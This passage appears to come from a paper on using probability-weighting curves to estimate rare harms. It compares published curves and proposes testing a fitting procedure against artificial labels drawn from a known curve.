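Using a published curve is also riskier for rare harms than for common ones. If the weight of a 50 percent chance were 0.62 instead of 0.45, a developer who used 0.45 would overestimate the harm by 38 percent. At a 1 percent chance, Prelec's curve and Tversky and Kahneman's differ by only 0.04 in weight, but a shift of that size doubles or halves the estimate. Alempaki and colleagues did not measure how far the weight of such a small chance moves.

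A developer can at least test the fitting procedure on the comparisons in a dataset by generating artificial labels for them from a known curve and checking whether the procedure recovers that curve. The developer would run this test twice, once with constant errors in the labels and once with errors that grow with the severity of the harm. For real labels, the developer could fit the curve to choices at risks of 1 and 10 percent and see how well it predicts choices at 0.1 and 50 percent.
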